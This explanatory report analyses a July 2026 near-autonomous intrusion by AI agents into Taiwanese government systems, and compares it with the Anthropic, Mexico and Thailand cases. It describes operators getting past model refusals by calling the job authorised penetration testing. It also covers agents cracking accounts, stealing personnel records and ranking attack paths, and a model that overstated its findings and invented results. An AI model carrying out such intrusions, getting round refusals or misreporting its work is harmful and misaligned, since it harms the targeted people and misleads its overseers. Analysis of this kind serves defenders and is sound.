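# The July 2026 AI-run intrusion and the long cyber campaign against Taiwan's government

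## What must a reader know about Taiwan's networks, its attackers and AI agents?

In the first four days of July 2026, an operator working in Chinese used a team of AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own next steps, to break into Taiwanese government systems and steal personnel records. Groups that investigators tie to China had by then been hacking Taiwan's government for more than twenty years, and comparing the July intrusion with those earlier attacks is the natural way to judge how much the agents changed. Analysts call such groups China-linked, a label that need not mean the state directs them. No government has publicly blamed China for the July intrusion. Most of the technical detail comes from one Israeli security company, Dream, which says it recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace" but declined to share the data with the Reuters reporters Blanchard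 and Satter.

### Beijing's claim and "hybrid warfare"

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off China's south-east coast. Its formal name is the Republic of China, because its government descends from the one that lost the Chinese civil war and withdrew to the island in 1949. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan.

Beijing nonetheless regards the island as Chinese territory. *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), a white paper by the Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, gives the official case. It claims that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times", citing first a gazetteer compiled in the year 230 and administrative bodies that it says the Song and Yuan dynasties set up. It then covers the Qing prefecture of 1684, the cession to Japan in 1895, the recovery in 1945, and 1949, when,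 in Beijing's view, the People's Republic succeeded the Republic of China as the only legitimate government of the whole country. The white paper also cites United Nations Resolution 2758 of 1971, which gave China's seat to Beijing. The sentence it quotes from the resolution expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the leader of the defeated side, and does not mention Taiwan. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), accuses Beijing of distorting the resolution and calls Beijing's legal jurisdiction over the island a "false perception".

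In its 2022 white paper on Taiwan, Beijing says it prefers what it calls peaceful reunification, but also that "we will not renounce the use of force". Caixin's *Force Remains 'Last Resort' for Reunifying Taiwan, Beijing White Paper Says* (2022) highlighted that line on the day the white paper was published.

Taiwan uses the term "hybrid warfare" for the great deal of pressure that falls between those two options. According to Blanchard and Satter, officials include daily military drills near the island, disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks. Officials also speak of the "grey zone", which the Taipei Times (2025) defines as non-combat operations designed to put pressure on Taiwan. The two terms overlap heavily, but "grey zone" emphasises the level of force, while "hybrid" emphasises the mix of military and non-military means.

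Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau (NSB), counted 40 Chinese "joint combat readiness patrols" around the island in 2025 and reported that cyberattacks intensified during 23 of them, according to TechRepublic's *China Launched 2.6M Daily Cyberattacks on Taiwan in 2025*. The bureau believes the attacks were deliberately coordinated with the patrols. It may well be right, but the overlap is weak evidence unless we know how often attacks also rise when no patrol is under way.

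The bureau gives a more specific example from the drills of 29 December 2025 to 2 January 2026. According to Focus Taiwan's *CCP paired Taiwan drills with cyberattacks, cognitive warfare* (2026), the bureau found 799 suspicious accounts, more than 19,000 "controversial" messages, and millions of what it called hacking intrusions. The messaging campaign seems tied to the drills. The hacking figure is weaker evidence of a link, because millions of attacks in five days would be normal at the bureau's own average of 2.63 million a day.

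### Three bodies that guard and count

Three Taiwanese bodies supply nearly all the official information about these attacks, and they do different jobs.

The NSB is an intelligence service. The *Organic Law of the National Security Bureau* (1993), republished in English by the American research group FAS, places it under the National Security Council and has it coordinate the intelligence work of other agencies, including military intelligence and the justice ministry's investigators. The NSB mainly watches China, and Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's top intelligence agency launches PRC tip-off site* (2026) reported that in June 2026 it opened an online channel for Chinese nationals to send it information. The widely quoted daily attack counts come from reports the NSB publishes or sends to the legislature.

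The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) is responsible for protecting the civilian government's systems. MODA's Administration for Cyber Security handles policy, supervision, detection and response day to day. Under the *Cyber Security Management Act* (2025), agencies must tell MODA when they discover a security incident and then report what went wrong. MODA may audit agencies and requires them to take part in drills. The Act excludes the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, so MODA's statistics do not cover the whole state.

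The third body, the National Institute of Cyber Security, is the technical arm. The *Act for the Establishment of the National Institute of Cyber Security* (2022) makes it a public body outside the civil service, supervised by MODA. Its staff research security technology and help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and hospitals, handle major incidents.

The response to the July 2026 attacks followed this division of work. MODA said the Administration's monitoring unit detected the attacks and the Institute began sending out alerts on 20 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry described the source only as "overseas". MODA can detect and stop an attack without publishing an attribution, which is a judgement of who carried it out and for whom.

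### What counts as an attack

Officials and newspapers use the word "attack" for anything from a stray probe to the theft of state files.

Scanning is one of the milder forms of hostile activity. A program works through long lists of internet addresses and records which machines answer and what software they run. Scanning steals no data, but it often comes before something worse. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or service with traffic to make it unavailable. It can be very disruptive, and the public notices it at once, but the attacker doesn't need to get inside the system.

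Phishing works by deceiving people. A MODA bulletin, the *資通安全網路月報* (2025), described a typical case from August 2025. Hackers emailed government staff from ordinary Outlook and Gmail addresses, pretending to ask how to sign up for a volunteer programme. The attachment contained a program that would give the hackers hidden access to the computer of anyone who clicked on it.

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a system, whether through phishing, a stolen password or a software flaw. Intruders who are spying want to stay unnoticed, so official counts are most likely to miss this kind of attack.

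An attacker can also reach a target through its suppliers. Between June and December 2025, suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers hijacked some updates for Notepad++, a free text editor that many programmers use. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), they got into the hosting server that handled the updates and steered some users to tainted installers. Those users were following the standard security advice to keep software up to date. Governments are exposed in the same way through the companies that build and maintain their systems, so Taiwan's Act requires agencies to supervise their contractors' security.

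MODA's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* lists 73,093 pieces of threat intelligence gathered from agencies that month. Of those the ministry could classify, 49% concerned information gathering such as scanning and probing, 24% concerned attempts to get in, and 11% concerned intrusion itself. Agencies also reported 55 security incidents that month, but dividing one total by the other does not give a success rate because they measure different things. A count of thousands or millions of "attacks" on Taiwan is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it includes.

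### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists break an intrusion into stages because defenders can stop it in different ways at each one. *政府機關資安威脅與防護重點*, 張's briefing for Taiwanese agencies, uses a well-known seven-stage version called the Cyber Kill Chain. Five stages are enough to follow the events in Taiwan, and an invented case shows how they connect.

Suppose a port town has a Harbour Office that issues mooring permits. An intruder wants its staff records.

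In the first stage, reconnaissance, the intruder lists the office's public websites, finds a boat-booking page that nobody has maintained for years, and collects employees' names from public notices. Almost none of this looks suspicious to people inside the office.

The next step is first access. One clerk uses the same password at work as at an online shop, and the shop's customer list leaked long ago. The intruder tries the password and it works, and the Harbour Office's computers treat the login as the clerk's.

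The clerk's account has no access to the staff records, so the intruder has to move between systems. A handover note in a shared folder includes a technician's login for a test server. That server holds a copy of the personnel database, which somebody made for a trial and forgot to delete. A sequence of steps like this, from a starting point to the system the intruder wants, is called an attack path. There are usually several possible paths to try, and most of the intruder's time is taken up by those that lead nowhere.

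The intruder steals the database by copying it to a computer elsewhere, which may take only minutes. Persistence means keeping access after the first break-in. Here the intruder creates a second account with an ordinary name, to keep getting in after the clerk changes the password. Real intruders often do this before they steal anything, and they return to reconnaissance each time they reach a new machine.

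An intrusion like this requires somebody to read each result, decide what it means and pick the next thing to try, perhaps hundreds of times, but very little of it requires brilliance. In a human-operated intrusion, people do that work at every main step, even if scripts or AI tools help them.

### Why one account can open many systems

The Harbour Office intruder had to search for a second login. Many organisations have made that search shorter by adopting single sign-on, which lets one account open many connected systems.

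Single sign-on works through a central login service. An employee logs in to that service once, usually with a password and perhaps a code from a phone. The service then issues a digital pass with a signature that is very hard to forge. When the employee opens the payroll system or the document archive, that system checks the signature on the pass and lets them in without receiving the password.

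A single login service has good security benefits. Staff have to remember one password instead of many weak ones, and the organisation can require a second proof of identity in one place and shut out a departing employee by closing one account. But every connected system now relies on the login service to confirm who a user is. Somebody who steals an account, or a pass that is still valid, is therefore treated as the real employee and can open everything that employee could.

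A clerk's pass still opens only what the clerk may use, and a well-run system requires fresh proof of identity before it does anything sensitive. But permissions tend to accumulate over the years, and an intruder can use the list of connected systems as a map. In July 2026 the agents started from a single government portal and mapped 21 systems connected to it, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster* by the American security company Tenable. This does not mean that they entered all 21.

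### Chatbots, scripts and agents

People have used software to speed up break-ins for decades, and AI chatbots for several years. With either tool, a person still has to read each result and choose what to do next.

A chatbot produces text, so it can suggest how to approach a problem, but a person has to carry out each suggestion and report the result. A fixed script runs on its own and far faster than any human, but it contains only the steps its programmer foresaw. If the Harbour Office moved its login page, a script written for the old address would fail every time it ran.

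An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses an action, carries it out with tools, reads the result and chooses again. If the login page has moved, an agent can search for the new one or try the neglected booking page instead. Dream's strategy chief, Amir Becker, said of the July system in a CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), that "when an approach gets blocked, it researches new techniques in real time". Agents also make mistakes, and MODA's March report warned that an agent running around the clock may compress its memory to save space and lose the safety rules its user gave it.

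An agent framework is the software around an agent's model. It supplies tools, stores memory and can run several agents together. OpenClaw is the best-known framework that is open-source, meaning anyone may download and change its code. People mostly use it as a personal assistant. One user told MODA that it managed a calendar, compared prices and bought household goods. Such tasks require broad access. According to Axios, OpenClaw can run commands on its user's machine, read and write files, use the browser and email inbox, and store login details. Hermes Agent, from the American company Nous Research, is another open-source framework. Tenable says the July operator built the attack system from OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

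By July 2026, Taiwanese officials had been worrying for months that outsiders would hijack an OpenClaw agent that an official had installed, but the July intruder brought its own agent. In March, the digital affairs minister, Lin Yi-jing, had told legislators that MODA would watch how agents developed before deciding whether to let them into government systems, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. China had already restricted OpenClaw in its own agencies and companies.

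Frameworks also let one person run many agents. When 1.5 million OpenClaw agents joined a social network built for them in early 2026, the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person. Those agents were mostly posting messages, which is much easier than breaking into systems. The July operation was far smaller and ran in attack waves, with up to eight sub-agents working at once, each on its own target or technique.

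An operation is near-autonomous when people set the goal and build the system, and the agents choose most of the steps. Sources disagree on whether the July intrusion fits that description. The CNN report cites experts who believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, while Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) described a "hybrid" approach, meaning that the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents.

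## What happened to Taiwan's government networks in July 2026?

Tenable dates the agents' activity to 1 to 4 July, and the public heard about it more than five weeks later. Taiwan's government knew sooner. MODA said its monitoring units noticed an abnormal attack on government agencies in July, but it didn't give the day. The National Institute of Cyber Security began sending alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the last activity Tenable describes. The alerts came too late to prevent the theft of records, but they could still help other agencies close the same gaps.

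Dream published its findings on 12 August. The Financial Times, which Blanchard and Satter say Dream briefed first, ran its story the same day, and MODA issued a statement the next morning.

Dream did not name the country that was attacked, though many later articles say it reported an attack on Taiwan. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* (2026) lists the company's report under the title *Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia*, and Dream declined to be more specific when Reuters asked. The Financial Times identified the country as Taiwan. That identification seems reliable, because within a day MODA confirmed an attack of the same kind in the same month.

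It is less clear who noticed the intrusion first. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* credits Dream with discovering it, while MODA credits its own monitoring units. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Dream warned the affected bodies through national computer emergency response channels, but gives no date for the warning. If it came before 20 July, it may have prompted the alerts, in which case Taiwan's own monitoring would deserve less credit than MODA gives it.

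### The intruder's own records

Dream's evidence is an archive of files that the attack system produced as it worked. The archive surfaced online while the company was tracking hackers more generally, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). It holds 1,395 files, about 160 megabytes, and covers 12 attack waves, or roughly three a day.

The sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once, were labeled from A to Q, according to *Farming The Mainframe* in the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026). That would make seventeen over the four days if the system used every letter. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* wrongly says that "eight AI models" assembled the hacking tool. The operator assembled it, and the eight were agents, any number of which can run on a single model. Dream could not determine which model the operator used.

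Dream reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems and cracked 85 employee accounts. They got into internal systems with 84 of those accounts and copied at least 2,564 personnel records. Focus Taiwan's headline about attacks on "government websites" could lead readers to mistake the 85 accounts for 85 hacked sites. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many accounts the agents tried.

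In *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots*, Cardiet (2026), a researcher at the security company Vectra AI, points out that the counts come from reports the attack system wrote about its own work. Cardiet adds that Dream itself validated the rate at which cracked accounts gave access to internal systems. The other figures depend mostly on the attack system's own reports, which could be wrong because AI agents sometimes report success at tasks they have failed.

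Dream also has a commercial interest in the story. Shalev Hulio, Gil Dolev and the former Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz founded the company in 2023, and it works with governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Its strategy chief, Amir Becker, used the case to argue that governments "simply aren't ready" for autonomous AI, Lagonsin reported. This commercial interest is a good reason to discount the adjectives in Dream's publicity, but a weaker reason to doubt the count of personnel records, since counting the rows in a copied file takes very little judgement.

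### From a public portal to personnel files

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) is the fullest public retelling of Dream's report. The AI models at first refused to carry out some of the steps. The operators reportedly got past the refusals by describing the whole job as authorised penetration testing, which is a break-in requested by the system's owner.

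The agents began their reconnaissance at a single government web portal. They read the code that the portal sends to every visitor's browser and found references to other systems and to the shared login service. They used these references to work out the layout of the national single sign-on system and the 21 systems connected to it. They had not yet broken into anything. Cardiet says that any professional tester does the same in the first hour of a job, and that the new part was that the system ranked what it found and continued without waiting for instructions.

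One link led to a public documentation site with a guide for programmers connecting their software to the login service. The agents copied the guide, downloaded two sample projects and searched the sample code for flaws. According to Tenable, Dream called this a fully autonomous decision. It was probably the most impressive-looking thing the agents did in the four days, but it produced no confirmed way in. The breaches came through flaws on live servers that a standard test from outside would have found.

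The agents gained first access in more than one way. Some of the government's interfaces, the points where one program requests data or actions from another, required no login. Developers had apparently built some of these for testing and left them running, and they gave a working session to anyone who sent a request. Another interface did not check the signatures on login passes, so it would accept forged ones.

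The second route relied on predictable passwords. Cardiet reports that the agents got usernames from an interface that required no login, and that many staff passwords followed a pattern an outsider could guess. The agents gained access to the 85 accounts by trying likely passwords on an employee portal and solving the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out.

The portal was a low-value office system, but its accounts were useful because other internal systems accepted the same login. The agents tried the 85 cracked accounts on those systems, and 84 got in with no further proof of identity. SecureWorld describes access to internal "systems" and Cardiet describes access to "an internal system", so the safe reading is that each of the 84 accounts gave access to at least one system.

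With that access the agents copied the personnel records, an entire user database, details of the internal network and login details for internal databases. Blanchard and Satter say the personnel records came from Taiwan's justice ministry. They attribute this to Dream, but Dream would not name the government to them, so they probably got the ministry's name from the Financial Times. According to Lagonsin, the agents also set up a way to keep their access to a government web application. The stolen login details could also have let them back in until someone changed them.

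After the theft, the operation widened to the nuclear safety agency, the government's technology suppliers, a government email system and at least seven energy companies, but published accounts differ on how far it got. CNN wrote that the attack "extended" to the nuclear safety agency, and Tenable wrote that it expanded to "reach" the agency. Lagonsin made the strongest claim, that the operation "moved into" the agency and the energy companies. But Blanchard and Satter say the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities, SecureWorld also uses the word "scan", and Exploring ChatGPT describes reconnaissance aimed at all of these targets.

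The evidence supports a scan better than a break-in. "Extended" and "reach" could describe either, but most sources that name a specific activity describe scanning. None of the figures for cracked accounts or copied records refers to the nuclear agency or an energy company. Scanning a nuclear regulator can show an intruder where to try next, but it does not give the intruder control of anything nuclear.

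Cardiet reports that a Dream spokesperson told the magazine CSO Online that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of "the entity's systems", but declined to name the entity. It seems much more likely that the spokesperson meant one of the organisations scanned at the end, which would fit everything above, than the agency whose personnel records Dream says the agents took. Denying a breach of that agency would contradict Dream's own main finding.

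### How the system ranked attack paths

According to Cardiet, the July system kept a ranked list of 14 attack paths and assigned its sub-agents to the ones that scored best. SecureWorld describes two layers of scoring, one for individual findings and one for whole paths.

The first layer was Bayesian, which means it started from an estimate and revised it as evidence came in. The Harbour Office from the earlier example can show the general method, with invented numbers. Suppose 20 of every 100 old web pages leak staff names. A scanning tool flags 18 of those 20 pages (90%), but it also flags 24 of the 80 harmless ones (30%). Of the 42 flagged pages, 18 are real leaks, so a flag raises the estimated chance that a page leaks from 20% to about 43%.

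If a second test catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless pages, then of the 42 flagged pages, it will flag about 16 of the 18 that leak and two or three of the 24 that don't. A page that both tests flag has about an 87% chance of being a real leak, up from 43% with the first test alone. This increase depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If they get the same pages wrong, running the second adds very little.

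The second layer scored whole paths. SecureWorld says the system multiplied the fraction of steps already confirmed by the estimated probability of an "insurmountable blocker", meaning an obstacle that would end the attempt. Taken literally, that would give a path a higher score as it became more hopeless. The sensible reading is that the system multiplied by the chance of *not* meeting such an obstacle:

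score = (confirmed steps ÷ all steps) × (1 − chance of a dead end)

If the agents have confirmed three of the four steps in one path and estimate a 10% chance of a dead end, the path scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A second path with one of four steps confirmed and a 5% chance of a dead end scores 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. The first path gets most of the agents, even though the second is less likely to be a dead end.

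The order of the paths can change quickly. If a sub-agent working on the first path finds that the last system requires a code from the employee's phone, the estimated chance of a dead end might jump from 10% to 80%. The path's score would then fall to 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, below its rival's 0.24, and the next wave would work on the rival path instead. Human teams make the same kind of choice through discussion or individual judgment, but a formula lets the software make it after every result.

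The formula is crude, though, because it treats all steps as equally hard. A path with three trivial steps done and one very difficult step left still starts from 0.75. The dead-end estimate has to correct for that, and an AI model's guess about an unfamiliar network may not be good. The result works better as a priority score than as the path's probability of success.

SecureWorld presents one score as a probability. Before the system used the cracked accounts to enter internal systems, it estimated a 99% chance of success. It succeeded in 84 of 85 cases, or 98.8%.

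This is weak evidence that the system had good judgement. All 85 accounts tested the same trust link. If the link worked for one account, it would very likely work for the next, so we learn little more about the forecaster from 84 successes than from the first few. On the above reading of the formula, a four-step path with even one unconfirmed step can't score more than 0.75. The agents would have had to confirm every step already to reach 0.99, so the forecast may have been only a prediction that a route they had seen working would keep working.

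A proper test would compare the forecasts for many paths with what happened, checking, for example, whether about seven in ten of the paths scored at around 70% succeeded. The ranking of 14 paths might contain some of this evidence, but the published comparison covers only the most successful one, and even a poor forecaster can look good when judged only on its best result.

### What the agents did with failures

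When an approach failed, the system could look for another. In sessions labelled "Learning Cycles" in its logs, agents searched public databases of software flaws, code-sharing sites and published security research for techniques that suited the target government's software. The system used the results in the next wave of attacks.

Tenable regards this as adaptation rather than a fixed script. The description supports that, since the system brought in material its builders had not supplied. The research's contribution to the break-in is less clear, because the agents got in through old, familiar weaknesses that a competent tester would have checked for without doing any research.

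The system also rejected seven of its own findings as false. In one case, agents mistakenly identified a flaw in how a site handled database requests, presumably because the site was slow to answer. Other agents then traced the behaviour to an email server timeout. Dream says separate agents rechecked findings before the system treated them as confirmed, and six rounds of independent verification appear in the logs.

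This checking helps an intruder because a false lead near the top of the ranking could waste a whole wave, and a long series of pointless attempts gives defenders more chances to notice. It also partly addresses the worry about software that reports on its own work, because at least some of the reports were checked.

We can't judge how good the checking was from the seven discarded findings alone, because we don't know how many false findings got through. There is also reason to doubt that the checks were "independent". If the same AI model drove the agents that made a mistake and the agents that checked it, the checkers could make the same mistake, and six rounds of checking might catch few more errors than one. Outsiders cannot easily test this because Dream could not identify the model.

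### What Taiwan's ministry confirmed

MODA's statement of 13 August was short. *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* (謝, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the closest account of it. The ministry confirmed the attack, described the method in general terms and said it had finished investigating the source, the techniques and the extent of the damage. It did not publish detailed findings on any of the three.

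| | MODA, 13 August | Dream, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| When | July, with alerts from the 20th | Four days in early July |
| Target | Taiwanese government agencies, without names | A government in Asia, without a name |
| Tools | Hackers' own work combined with AI agents such as OpenClaw | Hermes and OpenClaw, with up to eight sub-agents at once |
| Weak points | Backup, test and other secondary systems that served as stepping stones | Predictable passwords, interfaces that required no login, excessive trust between systems |
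| Losses | No figures | 85 accounts cracked, at least 2,564 personnel records taken |
| Other organisations | No mention | Suppliers, a nuclear safety agency, government email, at least seven energy companies |
| Origin | Overseas | A Chinese-language operator, with no state or group named |
| Outcome | Affected agencies had dealt with the incident | Persistence on a government web application |

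The ministry confirmed an attack, but the claims that agents mapped 21 systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 records come from Dream. Some reports, including Tenable's, present these details as confirmed by the ministry. MODA's statement did not dispute the figures. That counts slightly in their favour, because a ministry accused of losing thousands of personnel files has a motive to correct an exaggeration, though it also has a motive to say as little as possible.

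The agreement between Dream and MODA about OpenClaw looks like the best corroboration, since Dream had the intruder's files and MODA could examine the systems under attack. It would be stronger if we knew they had worked separately. A victim's logs record incoming requests and may not show which agent framework sent them. MODA could have recognised OpenClaw from traces on its own systems, but it could also have learned the name from Dream's warning or from the Financial Times the day before.

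The ministry also said that the agents used backup and test systems as stepping stones, a detail missing from SecureWorld's list of the stages. This fits well with the leftover testing interfaces that Dream describes, and the ministry and Dream may be describing the same machines. The forgotten test server in the Harbour Office example shows why such machines are useful to an intruder.

MODA said the affected agencies had each finished dealing with the incident. That should mean they changed the stolen passwords, closed the open interfaces and removed whatever the agents had left on the web application, but the ministry did not list the repairs. It said it would keep watching for other possible attack paths.

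## How much did the AI do by itself, and was it the first case?

Much of the press called the July operation "fully autonomous". In CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it the first disclosed case, as far as anyone knew, of a fully automated attack against a government.

According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, Dream itself described a "near-autonomous attack", and Cardiet noticed that most coverage dropped the "near-". Dream gains from a dramatic story, so its choice of the weaker term deserves some weight. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, explained the term to the trade publication SC Media. He said people picked the targets, set the objectives and put the system together, and the AI then had "considerable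 operational freedom" within that mission. Tenable adopted Surace's description.

MODA called the attack a hybrid, which gives the agents a smaller part, but translations differ on what the hackers themselves did. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, translate it as "manual operations", while CNN uses "conventional operations". CNN's wording is a weaker claim about human involvement, because a conventional hacking tool can be left running after someone starts it, while manual work requires a person at a keyboard.

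Part of the disagreement is over whether "fully autonomous" means that nobody directed the steps once the operation had started or that nobody was involved at all. The second is plainly false here, but headlines rarely make the meaning clear. SecureWorld used "fully autonomous" in its headline and "minimal human steering" in its opening paragraph. It is more useful to ask who made each decision.

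### Who decided what

| Decision | Who probably made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which government to attack | People | Strong inference, but no published instruction |
| What to achieve | People, at least in outline | Inference; the wording of the goal is unknown |
| How to build and tune the system | People | Good |
| Which attack path to try next | Agents, with a scoring method that people built in | Good, from the system's own files |
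| How to carry out each step | Mostly agents | Good for the password attacks, disputed for the rest |
| Whether a finding was real | Agents | Good for the seven findings they rejected |
| Whether to move on to new organisations | Possibly agents | Weak |

Everyone who has commented in detail says that people chose the target. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose whom to attack and give the system a directive. Thomas, Surace and others seem to be reasoning from how such systems usually work. None of them cites an instruction from the archive that Dream recovered.

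That reasoning isn't conclusive, because agents can choose targets. On 30 July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a different Chinese-speaking operator who also used Hermes. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, that operator sent one instruction over the messaging service Telegram, and the agent worked out for itself which software products were worth attacking. But that agent was searching for vulnerable machines anywhere on the internet. The July agents started from a single government portal, which is a much better reason to think a person chose Taiwan.

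We know less about the goal the operator set, because the published accounts don't give its wording. If the operator asked for personnel records, the agents only had to find a route to them, but if the operator asked for anything valuable, the agents also decided what was worth stealing, which is much more autonomy.

The human work on the system itself is easier to establish. Dream wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop, that building something that works at this level "takes more work than 'just' running a model". The builders had to adjust it to the task, coordinate the agents and tune the way it made decisions. They may well have used AI to write the code, but people would still have been preparing an attack. Most accounts also credit the operators with getting past the AI models' refusals to take part, though Tenable credits the agents. If those refusals came partway through the four days, somebody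 was following the work closely enough to respond.

The strongest evidence that the agents acted on their own during the attack concerns their choice of path. The system's files record how it ranked its options, and Dream says the agents themselves decided to read the login service's public documentation. People still had some influence over these choices, because whoever tuned the scoring method affected every later ranking.

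It is hard to judge how much of the execution the AI did by itself. No human tested the 85 cracked accounts one by one, as Tenable stresses, but this is weak evidence of autonomy because attackers have used simple scripts to try passwords for decades. Stronger evidence is that the AI moved from those accounts to other internal systems without waiting for a person to read the results.

MODA hasn't explained what it meant by "manual operations". It may have meant only the preparation, or people may have done some of the break-in by hand, for example on the backup and test systems that MODA mentioned. Dream's archive is good evidence that the agents did a lot, but it can't rule out manual work, because it consists of files that the attack system produced. If an operator had logged in to a Taiwanese server from another computer and looked around, the server might have recorded the visit, but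 the archive might contain no trace of it.

A person also had plenty of opportunities to step in, since they could have read the results of each wave and adjusted the next one. SecureWorld mentions "internal status reports" in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Tenable describes what seems to be the same material as "internal operator communications". We could learn nearly everything about human involvement from an operator's messages, but little from reports that agents wrote for one another.

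It is well documented that the agents checked the seven findings they rejected. A human may also have reviewed them, but the system didn't need one to detect those errors.

The AI's role in the expansion to suppliers, the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies is the most doubtful. Tenable says that the agents chose when to move into new sectors. Dream wrote only that "the attacker didn't stop at primary targets", and "the attacker" could be the person or the software. Tenable also argues that the order of the targets matches what Chinese intelligence is known to want from Taiwan. The agents could have produced that order by themselves, but we'd expect the same match if a person had supplied a list. Until somebody publishes the instruction that started the expansion, or shows that there wasn't one, I wouldn't be confident in either explanation.

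"Near-autonomous" best describes the intrusion. MODA's term, "hybrid", also fits if the manual work was mostly preparation, and would be more accurate if people did a large share of the break-in themselves.

### Anthropic's 2025 case

By July 2026, several reports had already described AI agents breaking into organisations. The best known came in November 2025 from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Suspected Chinese state hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). At the time, experts had been predicting that fully autonomous attacks were another 12 to 18 months away.

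Anthropic estimated that agents working independently did 80 to 90 percent of the work while human hackers oversaw it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

That percentage depends on what Anthropic counted. If software performed 900 of an intrusion's 1,000 actions, the figure would be 90 percent whether the other 100 were all routine file transfers or included every decision about whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal. Quartz reports that the hackers still had to approve the model's actions, which suggests that they made some of the most important decisions.

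The operators had good reason to keep checking Claude's work. *The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI* (2025), a column on the case, reports that Claude often overstated its findings and invented results, including login details that didn't work, so an operator who trusted it would have wasted a lot of time. In the July operation, other agents did at least some of this checking, which is probably the most important difference between the two cases.

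Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to test its account. In the comments under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), readers discussed a post by djnn, who wanted traces that defenders could use to look for the attack on their own networks. One reader replied by quoting Anthropic's report, which said the hackers relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools" rather than custom malware. The reader wondered whether people really needed technical traces, or whether the attack's speed and scale were the main point.

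I think the reply answers about half of the complaint. Widely available tools leave fewer distinctive traces than custom ones. But the hackers' internet addresses and the timing of their activity could still have helped, and outsiders have no other way to check a percentage Anthropic calculated from its own records. In Anthropic's favor, it volunteered that its model made things up, which would be surprising in a report meant only to impress.

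The case also weakens any simple claim that the July intrusion was the first against a government, because government agencies were among the targets in 2025. The Daily Wire reports that the hackers breached four organisations and that Anthropic said the US government wasn't one of them, but this doesn't exclude the agencies of other countries. Anthropic's own claim to a first was about scale. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the company called the 2025 case the first documented report of AI-enabled cybercrime "at this scale".

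### Mexico and Thailand

There is no such doubt about Mexico. *Vibe Hacking*, a report by the Japanese security company Trend Micro, describes a Spanish-speaking group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The group had left one of its own servers exposed, and the files on it included the hackers' conversations with their AI agent, which ran on Claude.

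The agent helped at every stage, from first access to moving through internal networks, and in some cases the group stole data. The agent kept a folder of notes on each victim so it could resume unfinished work later. It also wrote many of its tools as it needed them, which makes them harder for security software to recognise.

The conversations also show that the hackers used the agent mainly as an assistant, supervised it, and interrupted and corrected it whenever it went in a direction they didn't want. Trend Micro concluded that the group "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent". The Mexican case came six months before the July intrusion and involved AI throughout, but with much closer human control than Dream describes in Taiwan. We can say this with some confidence because Trend Micro could read what the hackers typed.

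An intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance is a closer rival for the first case. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, describe an espionage operation that used one of the two frameworks found in the July case. They also learned about it from an exposed server, while it was still in progress. The server's files included stolen login details, the agent's logs and evidence that the hackers had already got into several of the ministry's systems, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

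Hunt.io and Diachenko concluded that the Hermes agent was working without anyone watching, but they couldn't establish how the hackers first got into the ministry. A person may have broken in by hand and then left Hermes to explore, which would make this case a less complete example of an AI-run intrusion than the July operation.

The Thai case probably became public before the Taiwanese one. Hunt.io and Diachenko notified the Thai authorities on 15 July and held publication for seven days, so they probably published around 22 July, three weeks before Dream did. We don't know which intrusion began first, because the Thai one was under way in mid-July and could have started before or after the Taiwanese one.

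### Which "first" survives

The July operation wasn't the first time hackers used AI agents against a government. Anthropic's case and the Mexico case both came earlier, and in Mexico an agent had already helped from first access through to theft. The first disclosed case of an agent working unattended inside a government's network was probably the one in Thailand.

The July operation may still be a first in a narrower sense. As of 12 August, when Dream published its findings, it appears to have been the first publicly documented case in which hackers' AI agents went from reconnaissance to stealing government records while choosing most of the steps themselves. The claim needs all of those qualifiers, and it relies heavily on Dream's account of who chose the steps. Lagonsin's wording, "one of the first documented cases", is much safer.

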